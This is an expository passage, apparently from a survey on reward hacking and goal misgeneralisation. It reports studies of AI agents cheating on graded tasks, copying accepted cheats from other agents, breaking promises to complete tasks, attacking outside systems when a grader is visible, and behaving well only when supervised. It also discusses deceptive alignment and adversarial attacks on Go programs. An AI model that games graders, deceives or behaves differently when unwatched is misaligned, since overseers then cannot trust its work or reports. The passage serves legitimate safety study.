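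The opponent was equally strong under both prompts, so the drop in cheating can't be because honest play failed less often. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence sets an obviously impossible task and leaves the agent unsure what it should do. The sentence might also seem to permit outside help, since using one algorithm is a sensible way to beat another. The new wording made the task seem more achievable and outside help seem less acceptable, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that a cheating rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, since changing one sentence cut Astra's rate from 90 to 15 per cent of chess games.

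Explicit reminders had a similarly large effect on CheatBench as a whole. The table gives Phan and colleagues' average scores across the ten categories, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |

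The checkers that rejected honest work kept rejecting it after the reminders, but GPT-6 Astra stopped cheating almost entirely. Much of its earlier cheating therefore depended on the rule being unstated. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in most runs even when told not to, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for its behavior.

Cheating rates can also depend on the *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and passes its actions to the computer. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. Other models' averages changed much less, and GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly. Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect when they changed the harness for two models on BaitBench.

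### Learning to cheat from what is in view

An agent can learn during a conversation without any change to its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A language model's next action depends on all the text in its context, so an example of cheating can make cheating more likely for as long as the example stays there.

Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first opened the answer file, but once they had, they almost always did it again. An agent that has found the file knows where to look in the next game, so repeating the exploit takes much less effort than discovering it. Roth and colleagues' description of cheating as "addictive" is therefore misleading.

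Vaid studied how cheating passes between agents. Teams of 4 or 16 agents shared a record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected otherwise. The record was empty in the first round, but 33 per cent of the agents still cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling them that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

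Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An accepted cheat shows agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Far fewer copied it when it was labelled rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

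In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which programs to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that later saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Unlike a penalty in training, the reviewer's rejection only adds a word to a text file and leaves the cheating code visible.

To test whether the effect carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Removing the conversation therefore removed most of the difference, as one would expect if the agents had learned from context.

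Cheating can spread in a way that looks like drift. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see its neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. No model's parameters changed. When the networks moved to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

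Susceptibility also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other models did copy the cheats. The danger could last if a developer trained a later model on the accepted programs, because the cheat could become part of that model's parameters, but Vaid did not test this.

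## What does the agent learn to pursue?

Training scores measure how well an agent did in the situations it met, not what it would do when the behaviour that earned reward differs from the behaviour the designer wanted. The *learned objective* is what the trained agent actually pursues in its behaviour. Several learned objectives can produce the same training scores, and only some would keep an agent within the rules once nobody enforces them.

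### One record, several objectives

Suppose engineers train a language-model agent to play Pong. The rules forbid corner shots, which exploit a bug that lets the ball pass through the opponent's paddle, and a referee program counts any game with a corner shot as a loss. By the end of training, the agent wins nearly every game without using corner shots.

The agent may have learned to win within the rules, as the engineers wanted. It may instead have learned to get the higher score by any means, avoiding corner shots only because the referee turned them into losses. It may have learned to avoid the −1 that follows a loss, or to do whatever it believes the scorer will mark highly. It may also have learned a collection of habits, such as moving toward the ball and hitting it with the flat of the paddle, that win games without serving any single aim.

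Now the engineers switch off the referee and tell the agent. The instructions still forbid corner shots. The table shows what each agent would do in two situations.

| What the agent learned | A corner shot would save a lost game | It could pause a lost game forever |
|---|---|---|
| Win within the rules | Leaves it alone | Plays on |
| Get the higher score | Takes it | Plays on, because a paused game is not a win |
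| Avoid the −1 | Takes it | Pauses |
| Please the scorer | Takes it if it believes the scorer only counts points | Pauses if it believes the scorer prefers that to a loss |
| Habits | Leaves it alone | Plays on |

If nobody keeps score, neither the agent that avoids the −1 nor the agent that pleases the scorer has a reason to play well. The agent that acts from habit would play as before, but only while the game looks familiar. If the paddles were a different shape, it might hit the ball with a corner because its habits don't suit the new shape.

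Training cannot select between these agents because the reward affects the policy-gradient update only through the advantage, which is a number. Let R be the reward the designer has in mind and R′ a different one. If R(τ) = R′(τ) for every attempt τ that occurs in training, both rewards give the same advantages and therefore the same updates, so training ends with the same parameters θ. The agent's behaviour outside training then depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning the patterns that its network and learning algorithm pick up most easily.

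For the same reason, penalising losses does not by itself produce an agent whose goal is to avoid losing. Group-relative training treats scores of +1 and −1 like scores of 1 and 0, so the engineers would get the same agent whether they penalised losses or rewarded wins.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the problem in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the attempt. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

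The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin itself.

They also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. The original levels were varied enough to teach the agent to run and jump almost anywhere, but in all of them going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. The few altered levels rewarded the two goals differently, so training could favour one over the other.

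An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

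The original result could mean that the agent had learned to go right, or that it had learned to head for the wall next to where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall.

The algorithm also trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. If the policy had pursued the situations the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a trained system may not have a single objective.

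### Following a bad guide

Agents can also keep pursuing the wrong goal while observing that their score is falling. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in a correct order, which changes from one attempt to the next. The agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and receives its past rewards as part of its input.

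During training, the agent sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared at random partway through an attempt. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, collecting one penalty after another, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

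This agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to avoid losing reward, even though it had lost reward for visiting wrong spheres throughout training and could observe each new loss. Following was a reliable way to score well while every partner was right, and the agent probably had little practice at abandoning a partner that was wrong. One proposed fix is to train it with a wider range of partners.

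An agent can also keep protecting itself after the danger has passed. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents in a grid world gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. They could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The researchers trained some agents on attempts of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In attempts of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on attempts of 100 steps had practised without monsters and did not have this problem.

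Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a failure in a new situation is goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still capable of the intended task there and its behaviour fits some other goal. With its view turned upside down, the first agent got stuck near the top of the map. It could no longer act coherently, so there was no goal to attribute to it, and the failure doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation.

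### Right reward, wrong goal

The CoinRun agent and the CoastRunners boat both did something their designers didn't want, but for different reasons. The boat circled the lagoon because that earned more points than racing, so its reward was wrong. The CoinRun reward was right, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin and scored zero if it ran past. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which scores well on the training reward, from goal misgeneralisation, which scores badly on it.

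The remedies also differ. The CoinRun reward didn't need to change, because the problem was that the training levels didn't separate the two goals. More varied racecourses wouldn't have stopped the boat from circling wherever circling still earned more than racing.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in one system. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for editing tests. The reward is wrong, and the agent could learn different goals from it. If it has learned to edit any test file it finds, it will behave normally in a project without test files. If it has learned to make its work look successful, it might write a false report in that project. If it has learned to please a grader, its behaviour will depend on whether it thinks there is one. Counting how often it edited tests in training would not distinguish between these goals.

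### Goals inside the network

Much of the vocabulary in this discussion comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The *base objective* is the criterion that the training process uses, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. The *behavioural objective* is what the trained system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, and corresponds to the learned objective as defined here.

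They add that a trained network might itself be an optimiser, searching through possible plans or outputs and picking those that score highly by a standard represented inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal standard the *mesa-objective*. Training finds the mesa-objective without programmers writing it, and keeps it if it leads to good scores.

Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red:

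- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The two objectives agree in every training maze. But in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that pursues O_alt goes competently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* for matching the internal objective to the base objective, and *outer alignment* for matching the base objective to what the programmers want. In these terms, the boat-racing reward was a failure of outer alignment.

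The worst case they consider is *deceptive alignment*. A system with an objective other than the intended one might understand that it is in training and score well to keep that objective from being changed. Such a Pong agent would have a perfect record, because it would obey the referee for as long as it expected training to continue.

Hubinger and colleagues support the general possibility with an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny, and say the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood. The CoinRun result doesn't clarify those conditions, because an agent can run right without searching through plans, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

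### Reward as a shaping force

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should not expect policy-gradient methods to produce an agent that pursues the reward itself, even if the agent is very capable. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would rather press its own reward button than put away the rubbish.

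When the robot puts rubbish in the bin and someone presses the button, training adjusts the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. In Turner's image, reward "chisels" grooves into the agent. The robot may later discover that the button causes these adjustments. On this argument, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to recognise and pick up rubbish and has never strengthened a plan to press the button.

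Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, an agent that cares about rubbish scores as well as one that cares about reward. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly pursue it.

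Mathematical results guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that these guarantees don't apply to real agents, because they require the agent to explore far more than it could survive. An agent that already cares about putting away rubbish might also avoid the button on purpose, since pressing it would train that concern away.

Turner's argument implies that a penalty for a losing attempt makes particular actions less likely in particular situations, without creating a general wish to avoid penalties. The robot that drives into the pit in the maze fits this description, since it can do so without any concept of points. The idealised agent in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* pursues reward by definition, so the proof about it doesn't automatically apply to a trained network. The agent that followed the bad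 guide is good evidence for Turner's view, since it did not become a reward optimiser even with direct access to its rewards.

Turner acknowledges that reward can become an agent's objective, just as some people seem to care about pleasure for its own sake, and expects agents to have a weaker, secondary concern for reward. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, which is how today's agents are trained. Not everyone accepts the argument for other algorithms. The pseudonymous writer gwern, as reported in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of them.

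### The case for reward-seeking

Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward, so training had none to strengthen. A language model may start with such thoughts, because it was trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning. If some of its attempts include reasoning about what the grader probably checks, and those attempts score better, training will make that reasoning more common.

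This reasoning is also useful in more environments than narrower habits are. Going right helps only in CoinRun, but working out what the grader rewards can help with programming, mathematics and household tasks, so updates from every environment could strengthen it. Turner acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might have this effect, but replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that agents might learn reward-seeking because it is a simple goal that works across training and needs no further reasoning about a distant purpose. The post describes itself as speculation, much of which might be wrong.

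*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the competing theories are all justified in the same way, by proposing a motivation that leads to behaviour favoured by training. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, separates systems that want reward or something close to it from *schemers* and *kludges*. Schemers seek influence to serve some other long-term goal. Kludges pursue a mix of substitute goals, such as writing expected answers into a program or flattering the user. All of these systems could earn the same scores, so high scores are not evidence for one over another.

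Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a test for which the theories predict different behaviour. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. If the model follows the developer's wishes, each copy's behaviour should shift toward what the leadership in its documents prefers, and if the model seeks reward, toward what the grader prefers.

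They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 samples per figure.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
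|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as using double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, though the increase varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its tendency to favor one over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply more responsive to any preference they had read about.

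Learning to exploit tests had a similar effect. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version trained to exploit tests. A model that learns to get past a checker may therefore also learn to give more weight to what other graders reward.

These results count against applying Turner's conclusion to language models without qualification. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task to keep its promise, which comes close to choosing reward without doing the task. But it didn't try to seize control of the reward signal, as the robot with the button would. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary with the situation. A model might reason about graders when a task resembles its training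 and rely on ordinary habits in conversation.

### Cheating when a task looks graded

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied this dependence on the situation in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find to learn how malformed or impossible tasks affect a model. They called this version Hacker Opus.

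Hacker Opus cheated in dozens of recorded cases. One test simulated the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, and Hacker Opus chose to hack in that simulation too. Phan and colleagues say the study produced agents that attack outside systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

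This differs from what MacDiarmid and colleagues found, where learning to exploit checkers led to misconduct in unrelated tests. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as acceptable within a test, and so had no reason to behave like a villain elsewhere. This explanation is a guess, though it resembles the usual explanation of inoculation prompting.

The boundary is hard to explain if the model had learned to disregard rules in general, or to complete any task by any means. It fits an agent that seeks the grader's approval, since such an agent has a reason to misbehave only where it expects a grader to reward the misbehavior. It also fits Turner's account of habits tied to situations. Training on flawed, graded tasks could have produced a habit of cheating that a visible grader triggers, without the model pursuing anything the grader gives.

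To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could do as Højmark and colleagues did and change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards while keeping the grader in view. A model that seeks approval should stop cheating once it believes the grader rewards honesty, while a model with a habit of cheating in front of graders should keep cheating.

Some misbehaviour may be habit and some may serve a goal. Astral Codex Ten describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes, such as a sensational writing style, from multi-step plans, such as a hack. In this theory, a model shows its reflexes everywhere, even when the user objects. It carries out an elaborate plan only when the plan achieves something, and breaking into a company rarely helps with ordinary work. The theory is a hypothesis based on Nostalgebraist's everyday use of two recent models,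 and it has not been tested by measurement.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the boundary could be very good news because it would limit the damage from flawed training tasks. The size of the benefit depends on which tasks a model treats as graded. Ordinary programming work often comes with tests, a checker and a definition of success, so it can look much like a training task. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also state that a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether there is one.

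### What behaviour cannot settle

Each new test can rule out some objectives. The passable wall showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't heading for the wall, and the invented documents showed that the late version of o3 wasn't simply following its developer's wishes. But no finite set of tests can narrow the possible objectives down to one. For example, an agent whose objective is to go right would behave the same as one whose objective is to go right for the first thousand steps, in any level that takes fewer steps to finish.

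Tests are even less informative when the agent can recognise them. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the model reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because the graders would reward that. An agent loyal to users would have acted the same way. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the model through training because a capable model might suspect a test if the prompt stated them.

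An agent's written reasoning can help show what it is pursuing, but it is not a reliable record of why the agent acted. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Even an agent that writes "I want a high reward" could be stating a final goal, describing a step toward another goal or repeating language from text about AI.

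Observing a system's behaviour also cannot establish whether it searches for plans internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without pursuing any goal. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal computation, so finding out requires examining that computation. Shah and colleagues suggest using methods that do this to favour models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but warn that training could then produce a deceptive model that these methods also fail to detect.

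The hardest agents to tell apart are one that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately treats the two alike, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. They would behave differently if graders could no longer affect anything the agent cared about, since only the first would still have a reason to please them. To observe this, researchers would have to convince the agent that graders had lost this power, and an agent would keep behaving well if it suspected a test.

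## When is penalised behaviour unlearned?

A coding agent that has stopped editing tests under a penalty may have lost the tendency to edit them, or it may have learned to recognise when a checker will catch it. Its training record looks the same in both cases. The behaviour is *suppressed* if it is absent only where the penalty applied, and *unlearned* if it is also absent elsewhere.

Penalised behaviour counts as unlearned only if it does not return when the agent can see that the penalty is gone, when the agent meets a new variant of the opportunity, or after the agent has trained on something else. If that later training rewards the behaviour and never penalises it, any agent that tries it will probably learn it, including one that had never done it before. In that case, the penalised agent should take about as long to learn the behaviour as an agent with no history of it.

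An agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small environments in which an agent moves around a grid. Each environment has a visible reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden score for what the designers want. In one, the agent's route passes through a cell that shuts it down half the time. A button disables the shutdown, and a safe agent does not press it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to language models without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a near-perfect hidden score on the shutdown task, but only because it mistook the shutdown cell for an object to collect. It walked in, stopped moving and concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A different symbol on that cell might have changed the model's behaviour.

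### Cleaning up and covering up

A penalty takes away one way of scoring, so the outcome depends on whether the agent has a permitted way to score and is able to use it.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a 25-cell grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot earns a point each time the count rises by one. The true goal is to get dirt into the bin, but training never uses the amount of dirt in the bin.

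Osei trained one agent on the sensor alone. A second agent also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the attempt ended. The table shows what each patch is worth, leaving out small extra rewards that guided both agents toward the dirt and the bin.

| What happens to the patch | Sensor only | Sensor with penalty | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes it to the bin | +1 | +1 | +1 |
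| Robot covers it | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Robot picks it up and keeps it | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patch that stops looking dirty has either reached the bin or triggered a penalty. The sensor's total gain therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the sensor and the true goal.

As with the household robot's broken mug, the penalty has to outweigh the gain. If the penalty for covering dirt with the rug were only half a point, a robot that hadn't learned the way to the bin would keep doing it. Once the penalty exceeds 1 point, that robot scores higher by leaving the dirt alone.

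In its final run, the agent trained on the sensor alone scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing. The penalised agent also scored 23, delivered two patches and covered none.

The two agents differed in more than the penalty. The first trained for 500 attempts and the second for 800. Half of every batch the second agent learned from consisted of demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first never saw. Osei reports one final run for each agent, on the layout they had trained on, and doesn't give the number of training runs. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty and demonstrations together can replace covering with some cleaning on one map, but not how much the penalty would have achieved alone.

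An earlier version of the experiment suggests that the demonstrations mattered a great deal. Osei had stored them alongside the agent's own experience, and as new experience gradually overwrote them, the agent's deliveries fell back toward the level of the unpenalised agent, even though the penalty was still in place. Covering takes one action, while delivery takes a long sequence that an agent exploring at random seldom completes.

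The penalised agent did not entirely stop exploiting the sensor. Osei writes that its final policy contains no abandoned dirt, but the reported cost for that run is 1 with no covering, so the robot must have ended the run still carrying a patch of dirt. One possible reason is that the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by 5 per cent per step, and the penalty for undelivered dirt arrives only at the end of the attempt. If the robot picks up dirt 14 or more steps before the end, the discounted 2-point penalty is smaller than the 1 point it gains immediately, so keeping the dirt can still appear worthwhile.

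The figures for the unpenalised agent are also inconsistent. The sensor starts at 20, so a score of 23 means three patches no longer looked dirty, but Osei's accounting for the same run lists only two.

When an agent can't find the permitted route, a penalty may push it into a different violation. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, a robot on an island loses a point per step and has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the attempt. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 language models on this task, and those with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because the water, like the maze robot's pit, stopped the loss of points. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run, but the result was unstable across runs.

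### Letting the penalty find its own weight

Osei kept the penalty at 2 points throughout. *Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit on violations instead and adjusts the penalty to meet it. Training tracks the reward and the cost of violations separately, and looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected reward per attempt, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. A common method trains the agent on its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch, it updates the weight λ, using a step size α:

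λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it.

The household robot earned 1 point for a clumsy run that broke a mug and 0.5 for a careful run, so a fixed penalty of 0.3 left the clumsy run ahead. If the designer now allows one broken mug per 20 runs, so that d is 0.05, and sets α to 0.1, the penalty weight rises from 0.3 by 0.095 per batch while every run breaks a mug. After three batches the weight is 0.585, the clumsy run is worth only 0.415, and training starts to favour the careful run.

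The robot may keep breaking mugs, because every clumsy run within the limit still earns an extra half point. The best policy that satisfies the constraint therefore breaks a mug in exactly 5 per cent of runs. If the rate falls below that, the weight slowly declines until clumsy runs again score higher than careful ones. Setting the limit to zero removes the allowance, but then the weight can only rise. If even careful runs occasionally break a mug, the robot may eventually do best by staying in its dock.

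Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, was an early test bed for these methods. Its robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and the simulator records contact with hazards separately from the reward. Researchers can compare algorithms by how much reward they earn while keeping that contact within a given limit.

The limit applies only to violations that the system records. If the system randomly misses two of every three broken mugs, a limit of 5 recorded breakages per 100 runs permits about 15 in total. If it misses every mug that breaks in the kitchen, the robot receives no penalty for breaking mugs there, however large λ is.

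Osei also proposes a hard cap that would end an attempt, or block the offending actions, after a set number of violations. In the cleaning grid, this would guarantee that the sensor's gain exceeds deliveries by no more than the cap. But a program that blocks covering, like the edge of the Pong screen, makes the act impossible only while the block is in place. The agent might cover dirt again as soon as someone removes it.

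### When the supervisor leaves

Leike and colleagues designed one environment around a penalty that applies only some of the time. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A short route crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in half the attempts, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. The designers want the agent to go the long way every time, so the hidden score subtracts 30 points whenever the agent steps on the tile, even with no supervisor present.

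They compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that, in its version of the task, the shortcut returns 47 without a penalty and 17 with one, while the long way returns 41. The averages are calculated from these returns.

| Policy | Reward when supervised | Reward when unsupervised | Average reward | Average hidden score |
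|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Always go the long way | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

An agent that obeys only under supervision gets the highest reward. Making the penalty larger wouldn't help, because this agent never incurs it. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on their environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did not do well on the hidden scores where these differed from the visible reward.

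Çağatan and Zhao's results suggest that larger language models can learn to obey only when supervised. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Both gaps are about 15 points, as expected from an agent that crosses the tile in every unsupervised attempt. But an agent that also crossed it under supervision would lose an average of 15 points from the prize of 50, so its visible score could not average more than 35. The larger model scored about 40, so it must usually have gone the long way when a supervisor was present.

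Çağatan and Zhao attribute the unsafe behaviour to poor exploration, with the models finding the shortcut early and never discovering the safe path. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, finer credit assignment and a bonus for less predictable choices, but none of these helped. Poor exploration may explain the smaller models' low scores, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that had explored everything would still earn more reward by taking the shortcut when unsupervised. Changing that would require changing the reward or what the agent can observe.

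Hiding the supervisor would be enough to make the long way better. If the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, the shortcut would average 32 and the long way 41. With a penalty of 30, the long way would be better as long as unpredictable supervision covered just over 20 per cent of attempts. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections. They also suggest penalising any statistical link between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which would directly target the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour.

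The penalty only has to cover the situations in which training would otherwise reward the behaviour, though. The agent may then avoid the behaviour in other situations too. The agent in *Parenting* (2019) learned a similar task from 50 queries to its supervisor, who was always present during training. When the experimenters removed the supervisor, the agent kept to its best policy in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four it walked into a wall, which was incompetence rather than disobedience. The agent had never been rewarded for taking the shortcut unsupervised, so it had no reason to behave differently when the supervisor was absent.

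### New attacks on retrained Go programs

An agent may learn to avoid the particular examples it was penalised for. DeepMind (2017) described a simple case in which an agent learned to steer around a lake of lava, then ran straight into the lava after the experimenters moved it.

The most thorough study of variants comes from Go, and it concerns a weakness in the program's play rather than a broken rule. The program loses the game every time it makes the mistake, so the reward favours avoiding it.

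KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack that regularly beats it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it can no longer save them. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry out the attack without computer help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

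KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions taken from the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further against the new KataGo, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had used. The attacker's win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

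They also found a different kind of attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it will capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The table gives results for both defences. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

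| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

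The last figure comes from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page that accompanies the study. It shows that the defence had some value, since KataGo was fairly safe against that attack when it searched deeply. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, adds that the new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended program.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings. A human player who understands the danger of one ring can easily handle a larger or longer one, but KataGo seems to have learned something narrower from each set of losses. Replacing its network with a different architecture didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that practises against an identical opponent may never be punished for its own misjudgements.

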